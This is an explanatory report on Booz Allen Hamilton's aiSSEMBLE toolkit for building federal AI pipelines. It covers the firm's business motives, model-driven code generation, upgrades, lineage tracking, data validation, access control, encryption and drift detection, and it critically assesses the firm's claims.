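# aiSSEMBLE: Booz Allen Hamilton's open-source framework for building AI systems

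## What is aiSSEMBLE, and why did Booz Allen build it?

aiSSEMBLE (pronounced "assemble") is a method and a software toolkit with which Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor to the US government, builds AI systems from standard parts. The core of the software, aiSSEMBLE Baseline, has been public on the code-sharing site GitHub since April 2024. A developer writes a short description of the data processing or machine learning that a project needs, and the Baseline generates much of the surrounding code.

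### Booz Allen's federal AI business

Booz Allen is more than a century old, employs about 31,500 people and earns nearly all of its revenue from US government agencies, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to investors. Its customers include all six branches of the military, the intelligence agencies and many civil departments. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 10 percent of revenue in the year to March 2026. About 28,800 of the employees are "customer staff", so agencies mostly buy the work of the firm's people.

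The firm also calls itself the federal government's largest AI provider, with approximately 400 active AI projects. It bases its claim to be the largest on GovWin, Deltek's market research service, which ranked contractors by AI-related contract obligations (money that agencies have committed to pay) in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. In *aiSSEMBLE*, Sylvesto (2022) reposted an earlier version of the claim from the firm's own publicity. That version gave a market share of approximately 30 percent and cited Bloomberg Government. The ranking and the market share measure sales, not how well the systems worked or which tools the engineers used.

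In 2020 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for other agencies, announced a five-year, $800 million task order for Booz Allen to supply AI products to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The work ranged from labelling and conditioning data to moving finished AI products into systems already in the field.

### The work that each project repeats

Suppose one agency wants to predict which aircraft parts will fail and another wants to know which benefit claims need a second look. The two models will have little in common, but each project needs a pipeline, which is a fixed sequence of software steps that moves and transforms data, or that trains or runs a model. Each also needs code to package the software, install it on servers, control who can access it and record what it does. Programmers call such repeated code boilerplate. MLOps, short for machine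 learning operations, is the engineering practice of building, deploying and maintaining models in a repeatable way, and much of it consists of writing boilerplate once and reusing it.

Booz Allen's *aiSSEMBLE User Manual* presents the Baseline as a way to move effort from boilerplate to "value-added tasks". A second reason, perhaps the more interesting one for government work, is that teams often treat features such as drift detection, bias detection and provenance capture as nice to have and then run out of time to build them.

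Drift is the loss of a deployed model's accuracy as the data it receives changes. A model trained to predict part failures on one engine type will become less accurate as the fleet switches to another, and people may not notice without monitoring. Lineage, which is closely tied to provenance, is a record of which data, code and runs produced a dataset or model. An investigator who wants to know why a model made a bad prediction needs that record, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

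A federal system also needs an authority to operate, a government official's formal decision that its security risk is acceptable and that it may run. A model that performs well in a laboratory can still wait a long time for that decision, particularly if the team left security until the end. Booz Allen made this point in 2021, before it had a public product to sell, when it answered a request for comments from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. Its response, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, places the security requirements for an authority to operate in the design phase of a project, before any model building.

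In its launch announcement, Booz Allen (2024) uses the phrase "pilot purgatory" for projects that stall between demonstration and use. The firm gives no count of stalled pilots and names no example, so the diagnosis rests on its own experience. The diagnosis is plausible but partial. In its comments to NIST, Booz Allen sorted the risks to an AI project into architecture and design, governance, data quality and availability, adoption, and security. Ready-made code can help a great deal with architecture and somewhat with security, but it helps much less when an agency cannot get access to its own data or its staff have no use for the finished model.

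### One name for a method, a body of code and a service

Booz Allen uses the word aiSSEMBLE loosely, and some of its claims are hard to assess for that reason.

In the user manual, Booz Allen defines aiSSEMBLE as a "lean, manufacturing-inspired approach" to designing, developing and fielding AI. In lean manufacturing, which is most closely associated with Toyota, manufacturers standardize parts and steps and cut work that adds nothing for the customer. Similarly, a software team can start from tested components and familiar patterns instead of from scratch. The approach covers the whole life of a system, from data processing through model training to secure deployment.

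aiSSEMBLE Baseline is the software, which the manual defines as a versioned core set of capabilities on which a project can build. In the README, the introductory file on GitHub, Booz Allen divides its contents into pre-fabricated components that a project can use as they are and generated code that developers extend. Java and Python are the main languages. The Baseline is the only part of aiSSEMBLE that an outsider can download, run and check.

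Then there is the engineering service that the firm sells around the code. Booz Allen's *Artificial Intelligence 2023* (2023), a sales brochure, lists "aiSSEMBLE Engineering" among the firm's accelerators and puts under that heading the reusable software, two laboratories and a computing cluster for training models. More recently, in Booz Allen's *SI Capabilities*, a web page from 2026, the firm describes aiSSEMBLE as an open-source toolkit and an "integrated team approach". (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the firm now writes where it used to write AI.)

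Booz Allen credits aiSSEMBLE with its success in federal AI, but that success could be due to a way of working, the code or the engineers. Only a claim about the code can be tested directly.

### From internal method to public release

The ideas behind aiSSEMBLE are older than its name. Booz Allen's 2021 comments to NIST do not use the word, but they describe an "AI Reference Architecture", a blueprint of the components an AI system needs, which the company developed through more than 120 federal AI projects. The blueprint has sections on data delivery, machine learning and the "path to production". The README lists the same three terms as the contents of a new aiSSEMBLE project, which is good evidence that the software grew out of the blueprint. The comments also divide an agency's modernization into four phases: Assess, Architect, Assemble and Advance. The name may come from the third phase,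 but that is a guess.

Some code probably existed by then. The README includes a sample log of a successful build, dated 9 September 2021. The log does not name the project, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the toolkit already being in use inside the firm.

The earliest datable public description of aiSSEMBLE is the text that Sylvesto reposted in April 2022. According to that text, the firm built aiSSEMBLE to address recurring problems with speed, scalability and sustainment (keeping a system running after delivery) in federal AI work. In the 2023 brochure, the description changed to "proprietary AI software factory".

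On 30 April 2024 Booz Allen announced that government, academic, nonprofit and commercial bodies could use aiSSEMBLE Baseline for free. They would be able to access it over the ordinary internet without a VPN (a private network connection), which suggests that earlier users had to go through a restricted network. Booz Allen also called the Baseline a "first-of-its-kind, open-source iteration" of aiSSEMBLE. This could mean that it was the first open version of the firm's own product, which is true but not very informative. If Booz Allen meant that it was the first open-source toolkit for this sort of work, it gave no comparison with any other toolkit.

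Booz Allen's *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), a brochure that probably came out after the release, still calls aiSSEMBLE "proprietary". It counts more than 200 AI projects, up from nearly 200 in the April announcement. The label conflicts with "open source" less than it seems to, because until October 2025 the Baseline carried the firm's own licence, which restricted selling it.

### What the firm said it would achieve

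Three executives put their names to the aims in the 2024 announcement. Other aims appear only in its unsigned text.

| Aim | Who stated it | What the firm promised |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | John Larson, head of the AI practice | Groundwork for AI systems that clients can repeat and scale |
| Speed | Bryan Castle, director of software engineering for aiSSEMBLE | A shorter wait before clients adopt new technology |
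| Lower delivery risk | Jessica Reinhardt, director of AI investments | More consistent quality, because projects start from common software |
| Lower cost | Jessica Reinhardt | Savings for federal clients and so for taxpayers |
| Explainability | John Larson | "Explainable" AI for clients' most pressing missions |
| Security | John Larson | "Secure" AI for the same missions |
| Less vendor lock-in | Unsigned text | Modular, open-source parts |

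The announcement gives no measurements, such as hours saved or failure rates, for any of these aims. Repeatability more or less follows from the design, since here it means reusing the same components. Speed, cost and delivery risk should also improve if the components are good and a team spends less time learning the toolkit than it would have spent writing the code.

Explainability has to come from particular tools within the pipeline or from the choice of model, because a standard pipeline will run a model whose reasoning nobody can follow as readily as a simple one. A shared component spreads both its security strengths and its security flaws to every project. Open code frees an agency from one kind of lock-in (dependence on a single supplier), because another contractor can read the code and take over the work. But an agency that generates its pipelines with the Baseline still needs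 somebody to maintain the Baseline, and at launch that meant Booz Allen.

### aiSSEMBLE in the pitch for assured AI

Federal buyers want AI they can account for, and Booz Allen has catered to that demand for years. Its comments to NIST set out four "pillars": ethical principles, staff readiness, risk management and "operationalizing AI". Under risk management, a governing body sets thresholds for a project and checks whether the system stays within them. The reference architecture belongs to the fourth pillar and supplies what the governing body would need for these checks, including lineage records and drift detection. aiSSEMBLE inherited this role, though how much of it the code actually performs depends on its governance features.

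The firm also presented aiSSEMBLE as the base of more specialised offerings. In an announcement that appears in Defense and Munitions' *Booz Allen Hamilton*, it introduced five "AI stacks", or packages of technology and services, and said that its "recently launched AI factory, aiSSEMBLE" underpinned them. The page has no date, but the 2023 brochure lists the same five:

- Adversarial AI, a service for studying and improving a model's robustness against attack
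- Cyber AI, for machine learning in defensive cyber operations
- Vision AI, for building and running computer vision in the cloud or on devices in the field
- Generative AI, for adapting large general-purpose models to a particular mission
- Responsible AI, for managing risk across the life of a model

It is unclear how much of the Baseline's code went into any of these stacks. The announcement names no shared components, and it describes the adversarial stack as a "service offering", which could follow aiSSEMBLE's method without using its software. Booz Allen's 2023 brochure lists the stacks in one row and aiSSEMBLE separately, among the "horizontal investments" meant to speed up all of them. The 2024 brochure replaces Adversarial AI with AI Security and adds a Quantum AI stack.

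### Why a services firm gives its toolkit away

Booz Allen sells its employees' work, and whether it gains by making that work faster depends on the contract. On a time-and-materials contract, the agency pays an hourly rate, so fewer hours mean less revenue. On a fixed-price contract, the parties agree on the price in advance, and the firm keeps any cost savings and bears the cost of any overrun, as Booz Allen tells investors in its annual report. Reusable code helps the firm save money and avoid overruns. In the same report, Booz Allen cites a recent executive order that directs agencies towards fixed-price contracts. The order came too late to explain why the firm built aiSSEMBLE, but it strengthens the case for having it.

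Booz Allen probably published the toolkit, rather than keeping it in-house, because doing so makes the firm easier to hire. An agency that fears lock-in can inspect the code and keep using it after the contract ends. Castle said in 2024 that the open release would reassure clients about adopting the technology while Booz Allen kept developing its own distinctive products with it. According to the launch announcement, other vendors can now plug into the firm's way of delivering AI, including start-ups in which its investment arm, Booz Allen Ventures, holds stakes. An open standard that suits those start-ups' products would also benefit Booz Allen as an investor.

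The firm gives up little in return. It says in its annual report that its business does not materially depend on any specific trade secret or group of trade secrets. About 77 percent of its employees report holding security clearances, and a competitor that downloads the Baseline does not get the cleared staff or the contracts.

### From core tool to one toolkit among several

In the launch announcement, Booz Allen called aiSSEMBLE "the core tool" behind its position as the leading provider of AI to the federal government. Booz Allen no longer describes it that way in its 2026 material. The capabilities page still has a passage on the toolkit, which lists its pipeline templates and automatic creation of deployment files. But the technology overview in the 2026 annual report omits aiSSEMBLE, though it names other products, such as the cyber suite Vellox.

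The firm has turned its attention to AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with some independence. *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reported a partnership in June to supply AI for defence and national security. In July, a survey by Booz Allen (2026) found that federal agencies were adopting agents quickly despite gaps in trust and security.

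Booz Allen has a newer open-source toolkit for this market, Agent Foundry. Its *Agentic AI Technologies* page presents the toolkit without mentioning aiSSEMBLE. The firm again argues that teams build impressive demonstrations that never reach production and duplicate one another's groundwork, and that reusable components would let them concentrate on the mission. The components are different because agents need authentication, memory and secure ways to communicate with one another. Booz Allen says Agent Foundry cuts development time "from months to weeks".

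## How does aiSSEMBLE turn a short description into a working pipeline?

An engineer using aiSSEMBLE Baseline writes a short description in a text file, and a generator turns it into a software project with gaps for the work that differs between agencies. Programmers call this approach model-driven architecture. The "model" is the structured description, not an AI model. A metamodel defines which fields a description may contain and what they mean, a bit like a blank form that the engineer fills in.

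The generator is Fermenter, an open-source tool from TechnologyBrewery, a group on GitHub that says the tool converts functional concepts into "nearly finished applications". Fermenter runs inside Maven, which many Java projects use to fetch libraries and compile code. According to TechnologyBrewery's *fermenter-mda*, Fermenter needs a description and a "profile", which controls which files it creates. The same pipeline description can therefore produce program code under one profile and deployment files under another. Booz Allen supplies the profiles for aiSSEMBLE.

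### Creating the project

The engineer first creates a project from a Maven archetype, which is a project template. This takes a single command in Booz Allen's *Creating a Project*. Maven then prompts for a few details, such as the project's name, its address on a code-sharing site and a namespace (a prefix that keeps its code distinct from other people's). The new project has separate places for pipelines and deployment files, but no pipelines yet.

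The prompts don't cover some settings that matter later. The addresses where the project will publish its packages and Docker images contain the word "PLACEHOLDER" until the engineer replaces them. The licence defaults to Booz Allen's "closed-source-license", so an outside team has to remember to change it.

Version 2.0 came out in October 2025, and Booz Allen advises developers to use the newest archetype, but the command in its current manual still specifies version 1.12.1. An engineer who copies the command gets a project with the older deployment tools.

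### Describing the pipeline

Next, the engineer writes the description in JSON, a plain text format that pairs field names with values. Booz Allen's *Adding a Pipeline* gives a 17-line example called SimpleDataDeliveryExample:

| Field | Value in the example | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| name | SimpleDataDeliveryExample | The pipeline's name, which the file name has to match |
| package | com.boozallen.aissemble.documentation | The namespace for the generated Java code |
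| type: name | data-flow | The kind of pipeline, here one that moves and transforms data |
| type: implementation | data-delivery-spark | The technology, here Java code that runs on Apache Spark |
| steps: name | IngestData | The name of the pipeline's only step |
| steps: type | synchronous | In ordinary programming usage, that the caller waits for the step to finish |
| steps: dataProfiling: enabled | false | Whether to compute summary statistics about the data, here switched off |

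The example specifies the pipeline's shape and technology. The engineer has to supply the rest, including the data source, the destination and the rules for changing records. A longer description can add steps, and separate "record" descriptions can define what the data should look like.

### Building until the messages stop

The engineer then runs the build with `./mvnw clean install`. Maven starts Fermenter, which reads the JSON file and creates a module (a self-contained part of the project) for the pipeline, along with modules for deploying it. Fermenter prints a banner headed "MANUAL ACTION NEEDED!" when the engineer has to edit a file before generation can continue. The engineer makes each edit and reruns the build until no manual actions remain.

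The generator probably leaves these edits to a person because some files contain both standard settings and the team's own changes, and rewriting those files could destroy somebody's work. The instructions can be wrong, though. Booz Allen's *Releases* lists a fix in version 1.9.2 for an incorrect manual action that told engineers to add a component to a deployment file.

Messages about manual actions appear after engineers change a pipeline description and, in practice, after they upgrade to a new version of aiSSEMBLE. Booz Allen tells engineers to expect manual actions only in the first case, but its upgrade instructions end with the same cycle of building and editing.

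### Which code the engineer owns

For the IngestData step, the generator creates two main Java files. Booz Allen's *Spark Data Delivery Pipelines* shows `IngestDataBase.java` in the `src/generated` folder and `IngestData.java` in `src/main`. The first contains the scaffolding that runs the step. The second is a subclass, which inherits the scaffolding and adds to it. In this second file, the engineer writes the business logic, such as which records to read and how to clean them.

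The generator also creates three test files for Cucumber, a tool that runs tests written in near-ordinary English. They contain a sample specification, the code that runs for each of its sentences, and an entry point that starts the tests. The sample shows the engineer where to put tests, but it doesn't test the logic that the engineer has yet to write.

The two folders exist so that the generator can replace the scaffolding without touching the engineer's work. If the engineer adds a second step called CleanData to the description, the next build should create a new pair of files for it and leave the code in `IngestData.java` alone. Renaming IngestData takes more work, because the generator will look for a class with the new name and the engineer will probably have to move the old logic by hand. Changing the implementation from Java to Python means rewriting all the logic, since no generator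 of this kind translates it.

A third set of code is in ordinary libraries that every project shares. For example, Booz Allen's *aiSSEMBLE™ Extensions Data Delivery PySpark* is a package of support functions for pipelines in PySpark, the Python version of Spark. Booz Allen intends generated code to call most of these functions. A project gets changes to them when it upgrades to a new version of the Baseline, even if its description stays the same.

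### From a dataset to a trained model

A data pipeline produces a dataset. A machine learning pipeline starts from a dataset and does either training, which produces a model, or inference, which uses that model to make predictions on new data. Booz Allen supports Java and Python for data pipelines and inference, but only Python for training.

Booz Allen's *Configuring and Executing SageMaker Training Job* shows how the two kinds of pipeline fit together. Booz Allen dropped support for SageMaker, Amazon's service for training models, in aiSSEMBLE 1.10, so the guide no longer works with current versions. It still shows which code aiSSEMBLE generates and which code the developer writes.

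The guide uses the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The first pipeline has one step, Ingest, and the generator provides an empty function for it. The engineer fills it with code that loads the measurements, splits them into about 80 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing, and saves the three sets to Amazon's storage. The second pipeline has empty functions for loading the data and for training, testing and saving a model. The engineer writes a small neural network, with two layers of ten units and an output layer for the three species, and trains it for 100 passes over the data. MLflow, a tool for tracking training runs, then displays the accuracy and the saved model.

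The generator can guarantee that a project has a function for testing its model, but not that the function works. The guide's test function would stop with an error because it computes an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, with the default settings of the scikit-learn library. Those settings work only with two classes, and the Iris data has three.

### The tools underneath

Most of the work in a running aiSSEMBLE project happens in software that other people wrote.

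| Tool | Job |
|---|---|
| Spark | Processes large datasets by dividing the work among many machines |
| Kafka | Carries messages between programs, for instance when new data arrives |
| Airflow | Schedules tasks and runs them in the right order |
| MLflow | Records training runs and stores the resulting models |
| Docker | Packages a program with everything it needs, as an "image" |
| Kubernetes | Runs and restarts those packaged programs across a group of servers |
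| Helm | Installs and configures applications on Kubernetes from templates called charts |

aiSSEMBLE relies heavily on outside code. Booz Allen's *foundation-core-java*, the module of basic classes that most of the Java components need, declares 21 libraries, six of them only for tests. None is in Booz Allen's own namespace, and one comes from TechnologyBrewery. These libraries show what the code depends on, but counting them doesn't measure how much code Booz Allen wrote.

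Booz Allen has also been handing maintenance work back to outside projects. It used to maintain its own Docker images of MLflow, Airflow and Kafka, but switched to community images in version 1.9. According to Booz Allen, this brought MLflow from version 2.3.1 to 2.15.1 in one step. *Booz Allen Hamilton Launches Open Source aiSSEMBLE*, a news report on the open-source release, calls the Baseline a "software integration toolkit", which is a fair description.

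Integrating these tools takes work, however, because different groups release new versions on their own schedules, and a combination that worked last year may fail today. For version 2.0, Booz Allen had to upgrade Sedona, a library for geographic data, because the old version was incompatible with Spark 3.5. The company also added a shared list of library versions so that engineers test their Spark pipelines against the same versions that will run on the servers. A team that assembled the tools itself would have to find and fix such mismatches.

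### What version 2.0 changed for builders

Before version 2.0, a new project used different tools on an engineer's laptop and on shared servers. Booz Allen's *Deploying the Project* describes local testing with Tilt, which starts the whole project with one command and updates it as the code changes. For shared servers, the project includes starter files for Jenkins, which builds and tests the code, and ArgoCD, which compares the running system with its intended state.

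A project can work under Tilt but fail under ArgoCD. Booz Allen acknowledged that this mismatch could cause "hard-to-diagnose bugs". In version 2.0, it replaced both tools with Helmfile, which deploys a set of Helm charts to any environment. New projects get Helmfile automatically, and Booz Allen encourages existing projects to switch, though they can keep the old arrangement.

Version 2.0 also stops generating a separate module for integration tests, which check whether the parts of a system work together, in new projects. Teams that want these tests now have to design them, which takes more work but may produce better tests. Older projects keep their module but will receive no improvements to it, and Booz Allen plans to remove the related Fermenter profiles in version 2.1. The sample Cucumber tests for each pipeline are separate from this module.

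### How old projects keep up

Baton, another TechnologyBrewery tool, makes some of the edits that an upgrade requires. The engineer changes the Baseline's version number in the project's main Maven file and runs the build. Baton then applies a set of "migrations", each of which finds and edits a particular kind of file. For example, when version 1.10 moved to Java 17, one migration replaced `javax` package names with their `jakarta` equivalents.

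TechnologyBrewery's *Releases* describes several ways Baton protects the engineer's files. Baton backs up the files it changes, can apply migrations in a set order, and lets a team switch off any migration by name. One of the migrations for version 1.11 disables itself after its first run, because repeating it would be wrong.

The number of migrations roughly shows how much the Baseline changes in each release. Booz Allen lists 8 for version 1.9, at least 13 for 1.10, 12 for 1.11 and 3 for 1.12. Three in each release do little more than update version numbers. After the automatic changes, the engineer must still follow instructions for particular features and then complete any manual actions. Baton cannot assess code that a team wrote itself, and for the Java 17 upgrade Booz Allen advised teams to review their custom logic, which the upgrade could break.

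### Three kinds of repeatability

At the launch, Booz Allen (2024) promised "repeatable" AI. This could mean a repeatable project structure, build process or trained model, and the generator helps much more with some of these than with others.

aiSSEMBLE helps most with structure. Two teams that use the same version of the Baseline and describe the same pipeline will get the same folders, scaffolding and places for their own code. An engineer who moves from one project to the other will know where to look. The structures diverge as each team edits its files, but the shared starting point still helps a contractor that moves people between projects.

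A repeatable build is harder, because the same source code has to produce the same working software on another machine or at a later date. Shared version lists and fixed Docker images help, but the known issues for version 1.12 include an incompatibility between the Baseline and the latest releases of a Python library for Kafka. A project could break because its build downloaded a newer release of the library, even if no one had changed the project's code. Booz Allen told users to restrict the library's version or upgrade Kafka. Docker builds could also fail on laptops where Rancher Desktop, the tool Booz Allen recommends for local testing, ran without administrator rights.

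An upgrade can also change the data that reaches the model, even when the description and the handwritten code stay the same. Before version 1.12, a PySpark pipeline stopped with an error when a record lacked a required value. From 1.12 on, validation removes the record and the pipeline continues.

A reproducible model is one that somebody else can retrain with the same or nearly the same result. That requires the same data, code, settings and library versions, and control over every random choice. The generator does not provide that control. In the Iris guide, the engineer's code splits the flowers at random without setting a seed, the number that makes a random sequence repeatable, so each run trains and tests on different flowers. The network also starts each run with different random weights. The test set contains only about 15 flowers, so one extra mistake lowers the accuracy by almost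 seven percentage points.

An engineer could fix much of this with a few lines of code. MLflow keeps the results and the saved model, and a lineage record can show which data was used, but these records don't guarantee that anyone can repeat the training run.

### Does the generator write half of the code?

Booz Allen claims on its aiSSEMBLE product page that "intelligent automation" generates "50% or more of the code needed to field a functioning solution". The automation is Fermenter, which follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning.

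Booz Allen does not say what the figure measures. It could be lines, files or hours of work. It could include deployment settings and sample tests, or even the shared libraries, which the generator does not write. The firm gives no sample of projects and no method, and there appears to be no published measurement supporting the claim.

Still, the figure is plausible for a small pipeline, where the engineer writes 17 lines of JSON and perhaps a few dozen lines of logic, and the generator creates the scaffolding, tests and deployment files. The generated share falls as the engineer adds more code. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 lines. Its share is 67 percent if the engineer adds 500 lines, but 20 percent if the engineer adds 4,000. A claim of "50% or more" for all projects would need evidence from finished systems of different sizes.

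Even a careful count of lines would overstate the time saved, because some scaffolding is needed only by the framework and a team working without it would never write that code. The generated code is also the most predictable part of the project. In the Iris guide, the engineer still has to choose the data split, the network and the measure of success, which determine whether the model works well. A better test would give two similar teams the same task, one with the Baseline and one without, and compare the hours each spent up to delivery and through the first upgrade.

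### What a team pays for the help

The toolchain will suit Java developers better than data scientists. Maven builds even projects that have only Python pipelines, using a plugin called Habushu for the Python parts. Since version 1.10, every project has needed Java 17 and Maven 3.9.6 or later. Someone who normally trains models in a notebook (an interactive document for running code) has to learn a fair amount of Java tooling before the generator saves them any time.

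Fermenter is a niche tool. MvnRepository's *Fermenter* entry lists only eight other published packages that use it, although that count excludes private projects. New staff are unlikely to know Fermenter, and a team with an unusual problem may have few people to ask outside the projects that depend on it.

Upgrades are probably the larger burden over time. Between versions 1.9 and 2.0, Booz Allen removed aiSSEMBLE's SageMaker modules, replaced its method of querying data and changed its deployment tools. A team that had built on any of these had to adapt or stay on an older version. Staying is risky because at least 15 of the Java library upgrades in version 2.0 resolved security vulnerabilities. But a team without aiSSEMBLE would face many of the same library upgrades and wouldn't have Baton to make some of the edits.

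Whether aiSSEMBLE saves time overall depends mostly on how many pipelines a team builds, because the team learns the toolchain once but saves time on every new pipeline. Booz Allen can apply that learning to hundreds of projects, while an agency that needs a single small pipeline may finish sooner by writing the boilerplate itself.

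## What does aiSSEMBLE provide for lineage, security and compliance?

aiSSEMBLE has working code for recording lineage and checking data, and it connects to an outside tool for access control. Drift detection exists as code with almost no public instructions. Bias detection seems to be little more than a setting and a short description. None of this makes a federal system compliant by itself, though some of it produces evidence that an agency needs.

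### Lineage records

aiSSEMBLE's lineage code builds on OpenLineage, an open standard for describing how data moves between programs. OpenLineage defines a job as a recurring transformation, such as a nightly clean-up of maintenance logs. A run is one execution of that job, such as Tuesday night's. A dataset is something the job reads or writes, such as a database table or a folder of files.

A pipeline sends a START event when a run begins and a COMPLETE, FAIL or ABORT event when it ends. OpenLineage's slide presentation on the standard shows each event with the run's ID, the time and the program that sent it. The START event lists the input datasets and the COMPLETE event lists the outputs, so matching the two by run ID links a run's inputs to its outputs. Teams can attach further details, called facets, to a job, run or dataset.

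Booz Allen supplies data-lineage packages for Java and Python, which record what happens in data pipelines. A separate Python package covers models. According to its entry in the public Python package index, PyPI's *aiSSEMBLE Foundation Model Lineage Python*, it provides standard types for describing a model's lineage and methods for sending updates, and it works without the rest of aiSSEMBLE. depscope's *aissemble-foundation-model-lineage* lists only two dependencies for version 2.0.0: OpenLineage's Python client and Booz Allen's data-lineage package.

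These packages create and send records. A project also needs somewhere to store and search them, such as Marquez, the open-source repository in OpenLineage's presentation.

### Tracing a wrong prediction

Suppose a model predicts that a fuel pump will last another 200 flight hours, and the pump fails after 20. An investigator who wants to find the cause in the training data has to work backwards:

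1. Find the prediction in a log, which must give the model's version and the values it received.
2. Find the training run that produced that version. The team must have stored the run's ID with the model.
3. Read the training run's START event, which names its input dataset, say `pump_history`.
4. Search for the COMPLETE event that lists `pump_history` as an output. The matching START event names the original sources, here the maintenance logs of three depots.
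5. Open the data and code as they were on that day. The investigator might find that one depot logged hours since the last overhaul while the others logged total hours.

aiSSEMBLE's packages help most with steps 2 to 4. The team has to arrange the prediction log in step 1 and the saved copies in step 5. An OpenLineage dataset can be an ordinary table, and if the pipeline overwrites that table every night, the trace will lead to the right table with the wrong contents. The team therefore needs to keep dated copies and record which copy each run used, along with the version of the code.

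The pipelines also have to use the same name for each table. If the data pipeline uses `pump_history` and the training pipeline uses `pumps_v2` for the same table, the lineage chain breaks at step 4.

Even a complete trace can identify the depot's records only as a possible cause of the error. To test this, the team would have to correct or remove the records, retrain the model and see whether the prediction improves.

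A lineage record can also lead tools to show links that don't exist. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* gives the example of a job that reads customers and orders and writes a separate summary of each. A tool that links every input to every output shows four links when only two are real. The facet prevents this by listing each output's sources. It appears in the documentation for OpenLineage 1.53.0, but aiSSEMBLE 2.0 uses version 1.30.0 of the Java library. A team may therefore have to upgrade the library or write its own facet to get the same detail.

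### Defining a field once

aiSSEMBLE also lets a team set rules for its data. A "dictionary" defines types of field, and a "record" combines those types into the description of, say, a benefit claim. In Booz Allen's *Dictionary Metamodel*, one example of a type is `SocialSecurityNumber`. A team could define it as text that has to match a pattern of nine digits. Every record that uses the type then gets the same rule, and a correction to the dictionary reaches all of them at the next build.

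The rules cover minimum and maximum length and value, the number of decimal places, and text patterns. A type can also have default policies for drift detection, encryption and bias detection. This is a sensible design because a team that marks a field as sensitive in one place is less likely to forget about it in later pipelines.

The rules catch only malformed values, so a valid Social Security number that belongs to somebody else will pass. Booz Allen introduced nested records in version 1.11, but when Spark or PySpark checks a whole table against its schema, it checks only the outer record and not the records inside it. Booz Allen described this as work in progress and offered a separate method that checks records as individual objects.

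### What the 1.12 change means for an auditor

Since version 1.12, PySpark validation has removed records that lack a required value instead of stopping with an error that somebody had to investigate. If 10,000 maintenance records arrive and 400 lack a required depot code, the pipeline continues with the other 9,600. Its basic START and COMPLETE events could look the same as those of a run that lost no records.

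The new behaviour is reasonable for a pipeline that handles millions of records, where one bad entry shouldn't stop the nightly run. But missing values are rarely random. If all 400 rejected records came from one depot, the model will learn nothing about that depot's pumps, and the lineage record will still list the depot's log as a source. An auditor should ask for record counts from before and after validation and for a copy of the rejected records. A team could also set the pipeline to stop if more than a certain share of records, such as 1 percent, is rejected.

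The error used to occur when PySpark created the table, but the removal happens later, during validation. A team that relied on the error and never called the validation function would probably now let incomplete records through.

Version 1.12 also fixed the opposite fault, in which Spark and PySpark removed valid records if an optional field was empty and the dictionary had a rule for that field. Datasets from earlier versions may therefore lack valid records, so auditors can't assume that a change in row count after the upgrade reflects a change in the source data.

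### Access control

Booz Allen relies on AuthzForce, an open-source project, for access control. AuthzForce provides a "policy decision point", a program that checks access requests against written rules and returns yes or no. The rules follow XACML 3.0, a published standard for access policies.

This method is called attribute-based access control. NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2013), a draft for federal agencies, describes access decisions based on attributes of the user, the object and the requested operation, and sometimes on the surrounding conditions. For example, a rule could let maintenance analysts read pump records only from the agency's own network.

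aiSSEMBLE contributes an extension for AuthzForce and client libraries in Java and Python that send requests to the decision point. All three appear under the Apache licence in MvnRepository's *Group*, a list of aiSSEMBLE's published modules, so they were probably part of the 2.0 release. aiSSEMBLE's model versioning service requires authorization by default, according to its PyPI entry.

The agency still has to write the rules, keep its staff records accurate and make sure every program requests a decision and enforces it. Tessl's *Authentication and JWT Handling*, a guide to the functions in aiSSEMBLE's core Python library, lists a setting that turns authorization on or off and a function that creates a valid login token for a fixed, built-in user. The function is useful for testing, but a security assessor would want to confirm that nobody can use it on the live system.

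### Encryption

A team can encrypt chosen fields by writing a short policy file. In the example in Booz Allen's *Data Encryption*, the policy encrypts a field called `ssn` during the ingest step with AES, a standard encryption method. This protects the field from that step onwards but not in the original file, which the agency has to secure separately.

The keys need more protection than the guide's instructions provide. For AES, the engineer puts a 128-bit key in a settings file, and anyone who can read the file can decrypt the data. The other option is HashiCorp's Vault, which stores keys and other secrets. Vault normally splits its master key into parts so that no one person can unlock it, but an engineer following the guide copies all the parts from a log into one settings file, next to the root key. That might be adequate for a demonstration on a laptop. Federal systems generally must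 also use cryptographic software that NIST has validated under its FIPS 140 standard, and the guide does not identify any.

Booz Allen deprecated the Vault encryption modules for Java and Python in version 1.12 and planned to remove them in 1.13, but its next full release was 2.0. It appears to have dropped the Java module by then, since the latest version on MvnRepository is 1.12.1, still under Booz Allen's old licence. The Java module for encryption policies may also be gone. MvnRepository's *Artifacts using AiSSEMBLE::Foundation::Core Java* dates its last release to March 2025, seven months before 2.0. A team that depends on either module should check that it is still available before upgrading.

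Projects can still run Vault itself, because Booz Allen added a new Helm chart for it in version 1.12. They would need to write their own code to encrypt data with it.

### Patches and safer defaults

Security patches are one of the more useful things a shared framework can offer, because Booz Allen can update a library once for every project. MvnRepository (2025) lists a known vulnerability, CVE-2025-48924, in a dependency of version 1.11.1 of the drift module, but lists none for version 2.0.0.

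Other releases improved the default settings. Version 1.11 let Spark services log in to Amazon's cloud through an assigned role, which reduces the need to store passwords or keys. Version 1.12 moved two Docker images to a base from Red Hat, which maintains software for large organisations. Booz Allen has also recommended Kubernetes 1.30 or later because of security findings in 1.29.

Upgrading doesn't cover a project's own code, the libraries it added or the servers underneath, which all need separate scans.

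### Drift and bias detection

Booz Allen promotes the Baseline as an easier way to include drift and bias detection, but its manual gives engineers very little help with either.

Booz Allen's *Drift Detection*, from the manual for version 1.9.4, has only four sentences, of which three explain the idea and the fourth refers readers to the team. However, MvnRepository's *Artifacts using AiSSEMBLE::Foundation::Drift Detection::Engine* lists a service that other programs can use to check for drift and a Java client for it, both released in October 2025. The drift module also depends on aiSSEMBLE's alerting module, so it can presumably send warnings. There is also a Python client, but its description on Socket's *aissemble-foundation-drift-detection-client-python* is "TODO: document functionality".

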